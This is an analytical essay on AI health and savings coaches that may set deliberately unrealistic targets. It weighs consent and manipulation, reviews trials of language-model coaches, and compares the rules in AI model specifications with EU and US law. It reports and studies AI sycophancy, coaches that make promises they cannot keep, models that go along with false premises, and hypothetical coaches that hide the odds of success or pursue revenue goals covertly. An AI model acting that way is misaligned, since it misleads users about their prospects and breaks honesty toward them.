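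People can sometimes resist an influence they don't know about. In De Marco and Douglas's example, a company puts unhealthy snacks at eye level, and an employee who has avoided such food for years looks for something healthier. A user with a firm plan to walk 7,000 steps could ignore a target of 10,000 just as easily. So helping users resist the target can't be the only reason to explain it. Users also have an interest in knowing their chances of reaching a target when they decide what to aim for.

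Some objectionable targets pass the publicity test. Kant noted that a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels without defeating his own purpose. An employer could tell its staff, "You pay more for health insurance if you miss your step target, and we set targets that nineteen in twenty of you will miss." The scheme would still work, and employees who couldn't afford to leave would have to accept it. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* also argues that satisfying Rawls's publicity principle isn't enough to make a nudge acceptable.

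Some harmless methods fail the test. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. Similarly, a running app might call for sprints at random moments so that runners can't save their energy. Announcing the times would defeat the purpose, but keeping them secret doesn't wrong the runners.

The running app could pass the test by announcing that sprints will come without warning. A coach might similarly say, "One in five of my targets is nearly impossible, and I won't say which." Suppose those targets have a 5% chance of success and the rest have a 60% chance. A user who knew these figures would put the chance of reaching any given target at 49%, even when the coach knew it was 5%. The user would have no false belief about the coach's method, but would still know much less than the coach. Patients in drug trials accept a similar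 arrangement when they agree to take either a drug or a placebo without knowing which. Whether the coach's version is honest depends on what the user has agreed to.

### Agreeing to be pushed or misled

Cohen's description of an ordinary morning begins with someone who has set their alarm clock ten minutes fast so that a false sense of urgency will get them out of bed. A user who tells a coach "push me past what's realistic" is doing something similar. Both chose the influence themselves to help them do what they had already decided to do.

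But people who set their clocks fast know exactly how fast they are. When the clock shows 7:10, they can work out that it is 7:00, which is one reason the trick may wear off. They can reset the clock at any time, and a clock can't benefit from making them hurry. The coach's user knows that the targets will be high but not how high, and if the user starts to discount them, the software may respond by raising them further. The user can make the coach more like the fast clock by giving it a rule, such as "set my target 40% above what you think is realistic". The coach then turns 7,000 into 9,800, and the user can divide by 1.4 to recover the 7,000.

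Without such a rule, it is harder to tell what the user has agreed to. A user who says "Push me" has probably agreed to ambitious step targets. They may not have agreed to a target they have only a 5% chance of reaching, and they surely haven't agreed to strict calorie limits or false answers to direct questions. The more harm a target could do, the more specific the consent should be. A runner recovering from an injury should agree to a particular weekly distance, while a healthy person who wants to walk more can leave more to the coach.

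Users should also be able to change their minds, but some want a coach to protect them from doing so. A user might say on Sunday, "don't let me lower the target when I'm tired", and then try to lower it on Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more serious case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation.

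The coach can do that by reminding the user on Thursday of what they said on Sunday, and by delaying any lower target until the next morning. If the user reports pain or wants to stop altogether, the coach should let them stop at once, because they may have learned something since Sunday.

A user could go further and say, "tell me I'm going to make it, even if you don't think so". People do sometimes agree to let others mislead them. Poker players expect their opponents to bluff, and magicians' audiences pay for deception. Cohen imagines a couple on a bad date who fill the time by discussing abstract ideas without worrying whether their arguments are any good. Each picks up a few poorly founded beliefs, but neither manipulates the other, because both tacitly accept that this may happen. However, the couple probably won't base plans on those beliefs, whereas a user may well plan around what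 a coach says.

A user's request to be misled also tends to defeat itself. While the user remembers asking, they hear "you're going to make it" only as encouragement. It can mislead them once they forget the request or come to believe the coach now means what it says. But by then they don't know they are being misled, so they have no reason to withdraw their consent. The false belief may also affect decisions they weren't thinking of when they agreed, such as whether to enter a charity walk or what to tell their doctor.

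Advance consent works better for a short deception that ends with the truth, such as a surprise party, than for one that lasts three months. A company that offers the longer kind should at least give users a phrase, such as "tell me the real odds", that always gets a true answer.

### For the user's own good

A coach might defend an undisclosed target, even without consent, because the user ends up better off by their own standards. The user wanted to walk more, the target added 800 steps a day, and they were free to ignore it. Sunstein similarly argues that nudges always respect people's agency because they preserve freedom of choice.

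But the user's own standards may include more than steps. If Heath and colleagues are right about reference points, the user walks more but feels worse about it, and the coach can't tell from a step count whether the user thinks the extra walking is worth feeling worse. The company could explain its method after three months and ask users whether they would choose the same target again. It would also have to ask people who had deleted the app, since they are the most likely to say no.

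A user may object to being manipulated even if it leaves them better off. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis and plans to spend the evening drinking, but agrees they shouldn't. Friends who know this person worries about gaining weight share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person decides not to drink, unaware that the friends planned this. Susser and colleagues think the friends have manipulated the person into a better decision. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues argue that online manipulation harms people's autonomy more deeply than their finances.

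In the coach's case, the loss of autonomy is fairly concrete. The coach decided that 800 extra steps a day were worth three months of falling short, without telling the user that there was a choice. Renzo similarly argues that paternalists, even if they want only what makes you happy, don't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your own goals.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation does much harm to autonomy. She points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and argues that some manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. The user still chooses whether to go for a walk, but with a mistaken idea of what they are likely to achieve, which makes it harder to plan.

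Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the person who planted it, most people would approve. The coach's defender could therefore accept that hiding the odds is a wrong but argue that the benefit outweighs it. The relevant benefit is what hiding the odds adds to what an open coach could achieve. If disclosure would preserve 600 of the 800 extra steps, hiding the odds would gain the user 200 steps a day, or about two minutes of walking, which seems too little to justify it. The case would be stronger if disclosure destroyed the whole gain and the user were recovering from a heart attack. But that user would also have a greater need to know how their recovery was likely to go.

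### When the company benefits

The paternalist defence works only if the coach chooses the target that is best for the user. For some people, a target of 8,500 steps might produce the most walking, while 10,000 might produce the most subscription renewals. A company that gave them 10,000 couldn't claim it was for their own good, even if they walked more than they would have with a target of 7,000.

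A profit motive doesn't make an influence manipulative by itself. In Klenk's example, a marketer makes a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine, and needn't care about the goals of everyone who sees it. Cohen thinks the importance of a hidden motive depends on the situation. In one of his examples, David truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, while hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks David's motive doesn't matter if Dina asked for his advice, but does if he brought up the party himself, knowing that she was attracted to him. A coach that answers "what should I aim for?" well is like David when Dina asks, while one that proposes a new target unprompted, just before a subscription renewal, is more like David when he raises the subject.

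The conflict is worse if the company can make money from a user's disappointment. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "defeated" or like a "failure". Facebook denied offering tools to target advertisements at people based on their emotional state. Susser and colleagues say that targeting teenagers at such moments would undoubtedly be manipulative. A company whose coach sets unrealistic targets would hardly need to detect these moments, because it would know that most users would fall short on most days. It could offer them a paid "catch-up plan" every evening.

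A company could check its own motives by recording which target its app would choose if only the user's interests counted. If that target is 8,500 steps and the app proposes 10,000, the extra 1,500 are for the company's benefit.

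## How AI coaches set goals in trials and in use

The coach in the 10,000-step example picks the target it predicts will produce the most walking. The closest real system is the app Zhou and colleagues tested. It learned from each user's history and ended up setting goals that people could often reach. Most other coaches get their targets from a formula or a conversation.

Each week, the Apple Watch suggests a new daily active-calorie goal based on the wearer's recent activity, much like the adaptive goals in the step trials. Coaches built on language models usually ask users what they want and what gets in their way, then propose a plan they can accept or change.

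When a formula sets the targets, its designers can work out in advance how often people will meet them. Targets proposed in conversation don't come with that estimate. A language model might propose three 20-minute walks because many exercise plans in its training data look like that, without estimating whether this user will do them. A coach that makes no such estimate can't knowingly set an unrealistic target, but it also has no basis for telling the user that the target is realistic.

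### Percentages in a prompt

Some developers build realism into their instructions. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, trained a language model to coach people in the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing. To create training examples, they had GPT-4o-mini play both coach and client in 3,000 conversations. The coach's prompt asked for achievable goals and gave these increments for a client's first one:

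| Current aerobic activity | First goal |
|---|---|
| None | 5 to 10 minutes a day |
| Up to 150 minutes a week | 30% to 50% more |
| 150 to 300 minutes a week | 25% more |
| Over 300 minutes a week | No increase |

Someone who exercises for 200 minutes a week would therefore get a goal of 250. The increments work less well for people who exercise very little. Someone who does nothing gets a goal of 35 to 70 minutes a week, while someone who already does ten minutes gets a goal of 13 to 15. The prompt also tells the coach to consider the client's health, preferences and past experience, so a sensible coach could correct these goals.

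A goal set as a percentage increase isn't a forecast either. If the coach in the step example applied the 30% to 50% increase to its user's 6,000 steps, it would propose a goal of 7,800 to 9,000. The coach expects the user to reach 7,000 with an accurate target, so even these "achievable" goals would be ambitious.

The finished coach runs on a shorter prompt that omits the percentages but still calls for achievable goals. It is supposed to have learned the rest from the 3,000 conversations. Long and colleagues then trained it further, using another language model to score how well it drew out clients' reasons for change, handled their resistance and showed empathy. Over 12 rounds, its score for drawing out reasons rose from 2.2 to 3.8 out of 5 in conversations with simulated clients.

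None of those scores measures whether a goal is realistic. The practice conversations also ended after the coach's eighth turn, while the original ones typically had 12 or 13 coach turns and settled on a goal near the end. The coach may still follow the increments, but a high score isn't evidence that it does.

The judge's scoring rules also affect the coach's honesty. They give low marks for cheerleading, which should discourage a coach from saying "you'll definitely make it". But they penalise unsolicited advice and reward asking permission before giving information, so a coach might lose marks for volunteering that a goal has a 5% chance of success. It could avoid both penalties by asking, "Would you like to know how likely that is?"

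### Getting a goal out of a conversation

Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) began *GPTCoach* by interviewing 12 health professionals and 10 people who might use a coach. The professionals said they avoided handing out solutions, partly because clients rarely follow plans someone else made for them. The researchers then built a GPT-4 chatbot that asks about past experience, obstacles and motivation before discussing goals, and can look up three months of the user's activity data.

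In one example, a user called Alex would like to swim and jog again and "maybe train for a marathon". GPTCoach calls this exciting, finds that Alex averages about 8,500 steps a day, and describes that as a good base for a gradual increase. In an earlier draft of the reply, it also suggests starting with a more immediate goal. Alex keeps the marathon as a distant ambition and gets something achievable to do now. However, GPTCoach doesn't estimate Alex's chances of running a marathon, and a daily step count is weak evidence of them.

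Sixteen people tried GPTCoach for a single session. They strongly agreed that they felt supported, averaging 4.8 out of 5, and rated their motivation to change at 4.0. The study did not measure whether they became more active.

The researchers also compared GPTCoach with GPT-4 given only a basic coaching prompt, using 160 simulated conversations. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 tried to persuade the user without permission in 43% of its replies, compared with 8% for GPTCoach, and asked questions in 20%, compared with 98%. Many people who want coaching use a general chatbot. A model that gives advice before asking about someone's life is more likely to propose a target that doesn't suit them, though newer models may behave differently.

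### Bloom's four-week trial

GPTCoach led to Bloom, the Stanford app whose coach is a cartoon bee called Beebo. The user and Beebo agree on a weekly plan, such as a 20-minute walk at 8 am on three days, and the goal is to complete that plan rather than reach a daily number of steps or minutes. Bloom's developers instructed Beebo to suggest changes if a plan looks too ambitious. Beebo may also propose doing slightly more after a successful week, or something simpler after a bad one. This resembles an adaptive goal, except that the user has to agree to each change.

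*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested its app on 54 people with low or moderate activity levels. For four weeks, 26 used the full app and 28 used a version without a language model, in which they made their own weekly plans from a menu. Both versions had reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as users completed their plans.

Participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months, and the share getting at least 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled from 36% to 72%. But everyone had some version of the app, so the trial can't show how much of these increases the app caused. The researchers also paid participants at least $126, and the study ran in May and June, when people may walk more anyway.

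The language model did not clearly increase activity. Daily steps rose by about 690 fewer with Beebo than without it, but they held up better from week to week. Either difference could be due to chance, and Jörke and colleagues say that detecting small effects would have taken hundreds of participants. According to Stanford HAI, James Landay, one of Bloom's designers, thinks the simpler version was hard to beat because it already had features that most commercial apps lack.

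Users' attitudes differed more. The table shows average changes over the four weeks on five-point scales.

| Measure | With Beebo | Without Beebo |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that their current activity benefits their health | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with how active they are | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Enjoyment of activity | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence that they can exercise regularly | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance, because they measured so many things that some would have looked significant by chance. The survey also gives little support to their conclusion that Beebo made exercise more enjoyable, though several people said so in interviews.

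The first row is the most relevant to unrealistic targets. Beebo told users, truthfully, that gardening and walking round a shop count as exercise. This seems to have had the opposite effect to the watches that showed too few steps in Zahrt and colleagues' experiment. A target that the user misses most evenings could work against Beebo's effect.

Users completed 87% of the exercise time they planned with Beebo and 83% of the time they planned without it, so these plans were much closer to accurate targets than to unrealistic ones. Bloom is therefore evidence that people can become more active with realistic plans, but not evidence about whether they would have done more with harder ones.

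### Clearer goals and weaker intentions

Unlike Bloom, most general chatbots help with any kind of goal. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 543 people in the UK to set a personal goal, such as running a marathon, learning Python or getting promoted. They randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots:

- A form that explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then asked for one of each.
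- A scripted chatbot that went through the same process step by step.
- The scripted chatbot with examples that a language model adapted to the person's goal.
- A chatbot that checked each answer and asked for missing details, such as a deadline.
- A chatbot with all of these features.

The researchers expected the more advanced chatbots to produce more specific goals, better plans and harder goals. The first two predictions were mostly right. On a four-point scale, goals scored 2.2 for specificity with the form and 3.6 with the full chatbot, and plan scores rose from 0.9 to 3.2. Most of the improvement came from step-by-step guidance and feedback. Adding examples to the script didn't help.

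People rated the goals as no harder, and if anything slightly easier, with the full chatbot. This isn't surprising, since the form described a challenging goal as one that is "still realistic and attainable", and the prompt for generating examples specified goals that were more challenging but achievable.

People who used the full chatbot were also less intent on carrying out their plans, averaging 5.2 compared with 5.9 for people who used the form. Their goal commitment averaged 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for the form group. The paper reports the difference in commitment as not statistically significant in its main text but as significant in its appendix, which matches the published averages.

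Schimpf and colleagues suggest that people may have lost enthusiasm once they spelled out what their goal would involve, or may have felt that the chatbot had taken over. If the first explanation is right, an honest coach can weaken people's commitment just by helping them think a goal through, even before it mentions the odds. But the researchers point out that this loss of commitment may protect people from goals that don't suit them.

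The drop in intention may also mean less than it seems, because each person rated their intention to do whatever they had written down. Someone who wrote "go running" can sincerely intend to do it, while someone who wrote "run in the park at 6 pm on Monday" has to consider whether they'll be free. The second person could report a weaker intention and still be more likely to run. The study ended right after the conversation, so it didn't measure who did more.

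In 2022, Nicky Terblanche and colleagues reported that people with a chatbot coach reached their goals about as well as people with human coaches, and that both groups did better than people who only received information. The chatbot followed a script, so the study provides little evidence about how a language model would choose a target.

### Coaches already on sale

Commercial coaches use similar methods. In October 2025, Google began a public preview of a coach in its Fitbit app, built on its Gemini models. It asks about users' goals and circumstances, then creates a weekly plan and adjusts it as new data arrive. Runna, a running app that Strava bought in 2025, bases its training paces largely on the runner's current ability. A runner who enters an old personal best can get a plan meant for someone fitter, and may not realise that the app has no other evidence that they can keep up.

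Companies usually describe such plans as personalised. From this, users can learn that the app used their data, but not how likely they are to succeed. A plan could be based on a record of every step someone took in the past year, and 95% of similar people could still fail to complete it.

General chatbots are also gaining access to personal records. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. With months of step counts, a chatbot could check whether a goal of 10,000 steps is plausible before agreeing to help with it. But it might not check, since Jörke and colleagues found that Beebo rarely looked up health data on its own initiative.

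When an error spoiled a user's plan, Beebo also sometimes promised to fix the problem later, although it had no way to do so. Nobody designed it to say this. Even if a company keeps false forecasts out of its coach's instructions, the coach could still say "I'll get you to 10,000".

A wrong estimate by a savings app can cost users money. The American app Digit used an algorithm to decide how much to move from users' bank accounts into savings, and promised that these transfers wouldn't cause overdrafts. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that they often did, and fined the company $2.7 million. A warning about overdrafts would have been more honest than the guarantee, but users would also have needed smaller transfers to avoid them.

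### Being pushed and being told the truth

Some of Bloom's users wanted a tougher coach. One complained that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed, which no trainer worth paying would do. Another felt that Beebo was talking them out of exercise by offering to make the plan easier. But a third, who had felt overwhelmed by a trainer at the gym, preferred Beebo's gentleness. A fourth, who wanted to add strength training after finishing the first week's plan, was glad when Beebo suggested sticking with three days.

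The same person can want both strictness and kindness from a coach. One participant in the GPTCoach study wanted a "taskmaster" to point out missed workouts, but knew that they would already feel bad by then and would want kindness. In the earlier interviews, another person expected to need empathy on some days and strictness on others. A coach can't satisfy such people with a single setting for difficulty or tone.

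These users asked for more demanding plans and more accountability, and neither requires a false belief. One person imagined a chatbot pointing out that they had walked only 7,000 steps and were now sitting down, which would be blunt but true. A coach could also say, "You've finished every plan for a month, so I think you could do more," if the records support it.

The interviews are less informative about whether people want to know their chances of reaching a goal. Someone who asks for a push might be happy to hear that a target is a long shot, or might find it discouraging. Both studies also recruited volunteers willing to talk to an AI coach for research, and people who dislike such coaches may want something else. A company would do better to ask each user than to rely on a survey average.

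### Agreeing with the user's own impossible goal

An AI coach can also end up supporting an unrealistic target that the user chose. Suppose the user who averages 6,000 steps says, "I'm going to average 15,000 from Monday. Good plan?" A coach that replies "Love it, let's go!" has encouraged a target even less likely than 10,000, without having calculated that trying for it would help.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made it too flattering. In one widely shared exchange, the model enthusiastically backed a user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick.

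In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted them more. A coach trained on users' ratings may therefore learn to praise goals that users will miss.

In 2025, Shan Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with medical requests. They asked models to write advice based on a false claim, such as that one drug was safer than another when both names referred to the same drug. Some models complied every time, even though they could match the names correctly. The models refused much more often when the prompt permitted refusal and reminded them to recall the facts first. The equivalent for a coach would be to check the user's records before commenting on a goal.

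These studies didn't test fitness or savings goals, and Cheng and colleagues mostly studied personal conflicts, where it can be unclear who is right. A step target is easier to judge because the coach has data. But a coach may also hesitate to discourage someone who has just decided to change their life, and agreeing with them can seem kind.

Before most replies, GPTCoach chose one of 11 conversational strategies, one of which was to point out a possible problem with the user's goal or plan. It chose this strategy for 0.3% of its replies, or about one message across all 16 conversations. Perhaps hardly any users proposed an unsuitable goal, but the developers of a coach that almost never raises a concern should check how it responds when someone does.

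The Bloom user who wanted a tougher trainer was complaining about the same habit of going along with whatever people propose. A coach that does this will give timid users easy targets and overconfident users impossible ones. Making it more demanding would help timid users but could make things worse for overconfident ones.

Bloom has some protection against harmful goals. Its filters check Beebo's messages for problems such as encouraging unhealthy weight loss or failing to correct a misunderstanding, and rewrite the messages they flag. In tests on written examples, they caught over 90% of harmful messages. The filters might treat a false claim that a goal is realistic as inaccurate advice, but a message that says "let's aim for 15,000" and leaves out the odds of reaching it would be harder to catch, because it contains no false statement.

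Developers could test whether a user's enthusiasm sways the coach by showing it the same records and the same target in three versions. In one the user proposes the target excitedly, in another a stranger does, and in the third the user asks whether a friend should try it. The person's chances are the same each time, so if the coach calls the target realistic only when the excited user proposes it, it is responding to their enthusiasm and not to the evidence.

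### Unrealistic targets on purpose

None of these studies tested a language-model coach that deliberately sets targets it expects users to miss. Long and colleagues asked for achievable goals, Bloom's developers told Beebo to scale back overly ambitious plans, and Schimpf and colleagues steered people towards goals they could attain. When a coach in these studies supported an unrealistic goal, it was by accident.

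These designs reflect what the developers believed about good coaching, not a comparison showing that realistic goals work better than unrealistic ones. A company that believed unrealistic goals work better could get a very different coach by changing a few words in a prompt, and its users would see only the new target.

Researchers could adapt Schimpf and colleagues' experiment to test a coach that sets deliberately unrealistic goals, with and without disclosure, but they would need to follow people for months instead of stopping after the conversation.

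## What published AI rules, laws and professional codes allow

Many AI coaches run on a language model from another company, and that company's rules affect what the coach will say. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and in other companies' apps. Nobody can override its root rules, which mostly concern serious harm. Below those, OpenAI's messages outrank the app developer's, which outrank the user's. Honesty is a default that OpenAI, the developer or the user can override, but only with an explicit instruction.

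The clauses discussed here come from the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document that December, mainly to protect teenagers, and again in August 2026. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when a user assumes that an impossible target is realistic. Between the two revisions, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. It also said models shouldn't tell white lies that could be sycophantic and against the user's interest. This wording leaves more room for a helpful lie than the October text, which doesn't allow white lies meant to make people feel better.

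### A high target nobody asked for

By default, OpenAI doesn't want models to make statements they know are untrue, or to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A coach that thinks a user has a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 therefore can't say "you will reach 10,000", even to be kind. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and the model breaks the rules by saying it is sure she will. In another, the model shouldn't tell a user who is bad at drawing faces that it bets they are better than they think, but it can suggest exercises.

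"Let's aim for 10,000" contains no false statement, so whether a coach may say it depends on the rule about withholding information. A developer could argue that the user never thought about the odds, so withholding them didn't change the user's understanding. But OpenAI also wants models to volunteer anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and most users would be surprised to learn that their coach chose a target that 19 in 20 people miss.

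The rule covers only deliberate omissions, so it is stricter for a coach that has calculated the odds than for one that hasn't. Under a weaker guideline, which partly fills this gap, models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does.

OpenAI also forbids models from covertly pursuing goals that shape their messages, unless someone with the authority to consent has done so. This rule clearly covers a coach that, without being told to, picks targets to keep people subscribed. It fits a step-maximising coach less well, because the user also wants to walk more and only the method is hidden.

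Models should express uncertainty in ordinary language unless the user or developer asks for percentages. The coach would say "you'll almost certainly fall short" instead of "you have a 5% chance". A developer who wants the figure can request it in the prompt.

OpenAI's Model Spec has no rule for targets that stop working once the coach explains them. The closest example is a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints, not solutions. A student orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, but it keeps giving hints. The tutor withholds the solution for the student's benefit, and the student knows this. A coach could similarly refuse to discuss the odds of reaching a target with anyone, as long as it didn't let users believe that its targets were realistic.

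### A user who asks to be pushed

A user who says "push me" is asking for more difficulty and hasn't said anything about honesty. The coach can set a harder target, but the default against misleading the user still applies.

A user who says "tell me I'm going to make it, even if you don't think so" overrides the default. OpenAI also allows false statements when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, such as when a writer asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article. This exception fits a user who remembers asking for encouragement, but not one who has started to believe what the coach says.

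The Model Spec leaves open how long this kind of permission lasts. Suppose the user asks three weeks later, "Will I make it?" A later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, but this question doesn't obviously contradict anything. In unclear cases, OpenAI wants models to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies, which favours another "yes", but also to consider how much time has passed, which favours telling the truth. The model may not be able to see the original request, because ChatGPT shortens very long conversations and prioritises the newest and most relevant parts.

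The rules are clearer when users set their own impossible goal, such as averaging 15,000 steps a day from Monday. The coach should briefly mention the problem, then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user wants help writing a resignation letter for the next day, and the model points out before drafting it that the user has been saving for a home and wanted a stable income. Models also shouldn't change the facts to suit the user's opinion, so an excited user and a doubtful one should get the same assessment of the 15,000-step goal.

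### A developer who orders high targets

A developer can give the coach orders that users never see, and the wording matters:

| Developer's instruction | What the coach should do under the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| "Set targets 40% above the forecast." | Follow it, but don't apply it quietly if that would mislead users |
| The same instruction, marked confidential | Follow it without revealing it, and refuse to answer questions about it before resorting to a lie |
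| "Tell users they will reach every target." | Follow it, unless a root rule forbids it |

OpenAI gives an example of an instruction with no confidentiality label, in which a developer tells the model to use only metric units. If a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. Similarly, an AI coach could tell users that the app sets its targets high, without quoting the prompt.

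In another OpenAI example, a company instructs its bot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred says that it isn't sure, and OpenAI counts this as the correct response. An AI coach told to deflect questions about odds could likewise say "I'm not sure" even if it had estimated a 5% chance of success. OpenAI adds that misleading people with its models may break its usage policies, so OpenAI might act against the developer even though the model followed instructions.

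OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. That works for restrictions users notice, such as an app's refusal to discuss their diet, but users can't leave an app over a rule about targets that it hides from them.

OpenAI promises more for its own products. It has committed never to use hidden system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. It encourages other developers to follow some of its transparency principles but doesn't require it. A fitness app could therefore hide a user's odds of reaching a goal even if OpenAI's commitments would require ChatGPT to disclose them using the same model.

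Anthropic gives developers less room in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Developers can keep their instructions confidential, but they can't have Claude deceive users in ways that damage their interests. Claude also shouldn't tell white lies or create false impressions with technically true statements. Anthropic adds a version of the publicity test, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A target of 10,000 steps would probably fail that test if the coach hid that it was deliberately unrealistic, even if the extra walking did the user good.

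### How often models follow the rules

AI models don't always follow their written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

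These figures are weak evidence about coaching, because there are fewer than three conversations per clause, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The conversations are also simple and short, but a coach may first mislead someone weeks into a plan. Developers could use the same method by writing their own conversations, each with a forecast in the coach's data and a rule for what counts as a misleading reply.

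In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which focuses on keeping humans in control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation and intends it to guide model development from 2027, so it doesn't yet determine what a coach built on those models may do. Businesses that build on Microsoft's AI services already have to follow a separate code, which Microsoft reworded to fit new laws such as the EU's AI Act.

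### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of manipulation. This ban has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
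- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban concerns techniques and their effects, so it can cover a target as well as a claim about results. A coach that hides the odds of success to make users try harder might meet the first three conditions. But walking 800 extra steps a day is not a significant harm, and three months of mild disappointment probably isn't either. Significant harm could come from an undisclosed calorie limit for someone with an eating disorder, or from a running plan that pushes an injured person to catch up.

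The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include two examples close to coaching. One is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The AI Act's ban would cover this chatbot if users could be expected to follow its advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, even if the provider didn't intend the harm. The other is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission doesn't expect this chatbot to cause significant harm, although quitting is unpleasant. The guidelines aren't binding, but they suggest that regulators will consider a hidden technique's effects on people before objecting that it is hidden.

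The default against misleading people in OpenAI's Model Spec applies even when nobody gets hurt, but developers can switch it off. They can't switch off the ban in the EU's AI Act, though that ban doesn't cover harmless deception.

A separate part of the ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. A savings coach that set impossible targets for people in debt and then sold them loans would clearly risk falling under it.

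### Consumer law and implied promises

A practice can generally break consumer law without causing significant harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions about a product. A company that advertises "you'll lose 10 kg by June" needs evidence for that claim. The FTC also publishes a list of weight-loss claims it considers always false, such as the claim that a product makes people lose two pounds or more a week for a month without dieting or exercise.

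"Aim to lose 10 kg by June" is harder to challenge because a company can say it promised nothing, but the law also covers implied claims. If an app shows a new user this target during a free trial, a reasonable person may take it as a sign of what the paid programme can do. The same message has less effect on a purchase when the user has already paid for the year, though it could still affect whether they renew.

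The FTC's rules on testimonials come closer to requiring companies to disclose the odds. If an advert features a customer who got unusually good results, the company must generally make clear what people can usually expect, and a small "results not typical" note is rarely enough. An advert that used the coach's line "people who started at your level have reached 10,000" would need to add that most people get to about 7,800.

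One American rule requires sellers of business opportunities, such as work-from-home schemes, to state the number and percentage of buyers who earned at least a given income if they mention that income. The rule also covers incomes that a seller only implies, so calling the figure a target wouldn't necessarily exempt the seller. No similar rule covers a coach that helps an existing freelancer aim for $10,000 a month.

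European law bans misleading statements and the omission of information that an average consumer needs to make a decision about a product. The European Commission counts whether to keep using an online service as such a decision. A target that keeps someone using an app could therefore break the law if the coach leaves out the odds of reaching it, but a regulator would have to show that the omission affected the decision. British advertising rules bar adverts from claiming that people can lose a precise amount of weight in a stated period, but they don't stop a coach from proposing the same amount as a goal to someone who has already joined.

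### Financial targets and forecasts

By default, OpenAI tells its models to give information about money and health, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. In its example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. The model declines to decide for them but explains that index funds suit most people better. It isn't clear whether "aim to save $1,000 a month" counts as definitive advice.

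Financial regulators focus more on investments than on savings habits. In its rule on adverts by investment advisers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) distinguishes targets from forecasts much as philosophers do. It describes a targeted return as an aspiration and a projected return as an estimate, but regulates both as "hypothetical performance". Before advertising either, an adviser must have procedures to ensure that the figure is relevant to its audience, and must give people enough information to understand the assumptions and risks. An adviser therefore can't avoid the rule by replacing "we expect 12%" with "we aim for 12%".

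The SEC explained that investors may rely on such figures without seeing the assumptions behind them. An unexplained step target has the same problem. In 2023 the SEC penalised Titan, an investment app company, for advertising annualised returns of up to 2,700% on a crypto strategy. Titan had extrapolated from three weeks of results without properly explaining this.

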